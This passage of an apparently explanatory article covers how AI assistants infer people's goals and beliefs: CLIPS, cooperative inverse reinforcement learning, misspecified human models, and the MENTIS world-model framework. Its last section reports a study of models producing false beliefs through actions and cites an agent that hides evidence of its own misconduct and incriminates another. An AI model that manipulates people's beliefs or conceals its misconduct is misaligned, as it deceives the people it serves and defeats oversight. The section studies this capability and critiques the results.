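| Assistant | Mazes | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS (words and actions) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
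| Inverse planning from words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Inverse planning from actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – |

People who judged the mazes averaged 0.67. Nobody could reach 1, because the goal was ambiguous in some problems. In the mazes, the other assistants that the researchers timed took 1.26 to 1.68 times as long as CLIPS to achieve the goal. GPT-4V dates from 2023 and worked from a single picture of each maze, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

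One hundred people also judged what the person in the mazes wanted and how the robot should help. CLIPS's answers correlated at 0.93 with their judgements about goals and 0.96 with those about help. This is some evidence for the common-ground argument, because an assistant that does what people would expect of a helper should be easy to work with. But the person in the mazes was a program that followed the kind of joint plan CLIPS assumed, so the experiment doesn't show how well CLIPS would help someone who plans badly or doesn't expect the robot to take part.

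### When the assistant has the wrong model of the person

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out a general form of the problem in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the situation, a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the robot, and θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, while the robot starts with a prior over its possible values. Because they share the reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

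Teaching can mean doing a task less efficiently. To show a robot that her good knives should be washed by hand, Ruth might take them out of the dishwasher one at a time, although it would be quicker to take them all at once. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that good teaching is hard because the teacher has to think about how the robot learns as well as the task. Teaching should be easier if the robot draws the conclusions a person would. But if the robot treats everything Ruth does as a lesson, it will also draw lessons from her accidents.

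*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) greatly reduced the computation needed to solve such games and relaxed the assumption that the person is rational. In its solutions to larger games, the person taught the robot, which interpreted the teaching correctly. But the robot still needs some model of how the person chooses, and a mistake in that model can lead it to the wrong aims.

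Suppose Ruth likes soup much better than biscuits, with rewards of 10 and 4. The soup is six steps away and the biscuits are two, and each step reduces utility by 1. Soup has the higher utility (4 against 2), but Ruth never plans more than four steps ahead, so she takes the biscuits. The robot assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that Ruth has these rewards or that she likes both foods equally, with a reward of 6 for each. Its model wrongly treats her as considering every option and choosing by softmax with β = 1.

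If she preferred soup, the robot would expect her to take the biscuits with probability e² / (e² + e⁴) ≈ 0.12. If she liked both equally, the utilities would be 4 for the biscuits and 0 for the soup, and the probability would be about 0.98. The robot therefore lowers the probability that she prefers soup from 0.5 to

0.12 / (0.12 + 0.98) ≈ 0.11

After three such days, the probability is about 0.002, and more observation only makes the mistaken robot more confident. A robot with the correct model of how far ahead she plans would have stayed at 0.5, because she would take the biscuits under either hypothesis.

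*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a similar mistake on a grid, where a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. The paper compares robots that have a correct model of a person's irrationality with robots that model everyone as rational apart from random noise. Using the wrong model did far more damage than the irrationality did, and some kinds of irrationality even made people's aims easier to infer.

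A robot with human assumptions could still make this mistake, since most people who watched Ruth would also conclude that she didn't much care for soup. But Ruth could easily see why the robot thought so, and would know that asking for soup should correct the mistake.

A robot can also be wrong about the options a person had. If Ruth takes an apple because she can't reach the oranges, a robot that assumes she could have had either will infer that she prefers apples. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the most extreme case, the person's choice appears to be the worst possible one for their true aims, so the robot becomes more confident that they have the opposite aims. Other mistakes about the options do less harm, so designers may be able to make the robot err in a safer direction.

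An assistant that infers a person's goal can wrongly treat its own behaviour as evidence about that goal. Suppose the person has one of two equally likely goals, only one of which requires the assistant's help. The assistant expects to stand still on 90 per cent of turns if its help isn't needed and on 10 per cent if it is. If it counts its own stillness as evidence, one idle turn raises the probability that it isn't needed from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second raises it to 0.99. It would then keep standing still because it had stood still before. CLIPS avoids this error by treating its own actions as interventions and inferring the goal only from the person's words and actions.

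How accurately a robot needs to model people depends on the kind of error in its model. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that it is possible to construct tiny biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identified assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Halving the model's error then halves the limit on the reward error, so improving the model is worthwhile even if it never becomes perfect.

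An assistant can also ask the person what they want. CLIPS cannot do this, but its designers suggest that it should plan questions that would reveal the person's goal. Fei and Zhao likewise think the best use of a model of someone's mind is to decide when not to act alone. If a robot is unsure whether Ruth consents or is distressed, it should ask her or call someone.

### Adding mental states to world models

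A world model predicts how a scene will change, for example after a robot moves an object. Most world models represent only physical things. Fei and Zhao propose adding what each person believes, wants and feels, and what they consider acceptable. They say this is worthwhile when a person doesn't see the whole situation, when their mental state changes which action is best, and when actions have a social meaning. For example, a robot needs such a model to judge whether handing someone a cup would be helpful or rude, but not to grip the cup.

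Their system, MENTIS, uses an existing language model without further training. Given a story and six possible next actions, it describes the physical scene and everyone's mental states, then works out what the main character can perceive and infer. For each action, it simulates how both the scene and people's minds would change. It scores the results on physical plausibility, fit with the character's beliefs and goals, and social appropriateness, then picks the action with the highest total.

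Fei and Zhao tested eight models on 448 stories in text, pictures or video. The table shows their average F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Options without the story | 31.3 |
| Direct answer | 63.3 |
| Reasoning before answering | 74.6 |
| Majority vote over six reasoned answers | 77.9 |
| MENTIS without physical states | 71.4 |
| MENTIS without mental states | 75.8 |
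| Full MENTIS | 87.9 |
| People | 98.5 |

MENTIS helped most with stories about relations between people. On these, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, scored 66.5 when answering directly and 92.9 with MENTIS. On stories about objects and resources, its score rose from 74.0 to 88.0. Stronger models gained less, with GPT-5.6 Sol improving by 21 points and the older GPT-4.1 by 28.

Fei and Zhao's results show that modelling mental states explicitly helps predict human decisions, but not that it is necessary, as they conclude. A model that reasons freely may also track beliefs without recording them in a fixed format. The comparison with six reasoned answers can't rule this out, because MENTIS simulates physical and mental consequences for all six options and probably uses more computation. Removing the physical states also reduced performance more than removing the mental ones, which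 fits the earlier finding that inverse planning works badly without physics.

MENTIS's scoring also rejects any action it rates as unsafe or illegal. This is sensible for choosing what a robot should do, but not for predicting people, who sometimes do such things.

Most of the remaining errors came from intermediate steps. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the correct consequences of each action, its score rose from 90.7 to 94.2, a larger gain than from correcting any other single step. An assistant needs to work out such consequences when it considers what Ruth will think after it moves her medicine. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another framework of this kind, in which a person's earlier mental states also influence later ones.

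### Using beliefs to influence people

A robot that can predict how its actions will change Ruth's beliefs can leave a note to tell her where the medicine is. It could use the same ability to keep her from finding out. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* gives more troubling examples, such as an agent that hides evidence of its own misconduct and leaves clues that incriminate another.

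That study, which found that GPT-5 was better than people at producing false beliefs through action, also tested whether skill at answering questions predicts skill at acting. In each task, a model received a list of beliefs to produce. It could move objects and send characters into or out of rooms, but could not tell the characters anything. The researchers also wrote a story in which the same beliefs arose and asked the model questions about them. The model passed only if it answered every question correctly. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, with percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

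| Model | Passed the questions | Succeeded by acting | Succeeded by acting, if it passed the questions | Succeeded by acting, if it failed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 82% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 38% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 36% | 23% |

All four models did about equally well on the questions, but GPT-5 was far better at acting. A wrong answer was a fair sign that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would also fail to produce the belief, but a poor sign for GPT-5, which still succeeded in nearly three quarters of the tasks whose questions it had failed. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that training models as agents may make them better at tasks that require acting. A developer who wants to know whether a model can manipulate beliefs therefore has to test it by letting it act.

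Models and people both produced true beliefs more easily than false ones, which the paper calls a positive signal for alignment. The signal is weak, because producing a false belief also requires controlling what a character doesn't see, so the difference may reflect only how hard the tasks are. The difference was also much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other leading models.

The tasks were also far simpler than real deception, because the characters went wherever the model sent them and never became suspicious. The leading models' success rates varied more than people's between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding, and the researchers say that shortcuts could explain some of the successes. The results also don't show whether a model would choose to mislead anyone, because the instructions specified which beliefs to produce.
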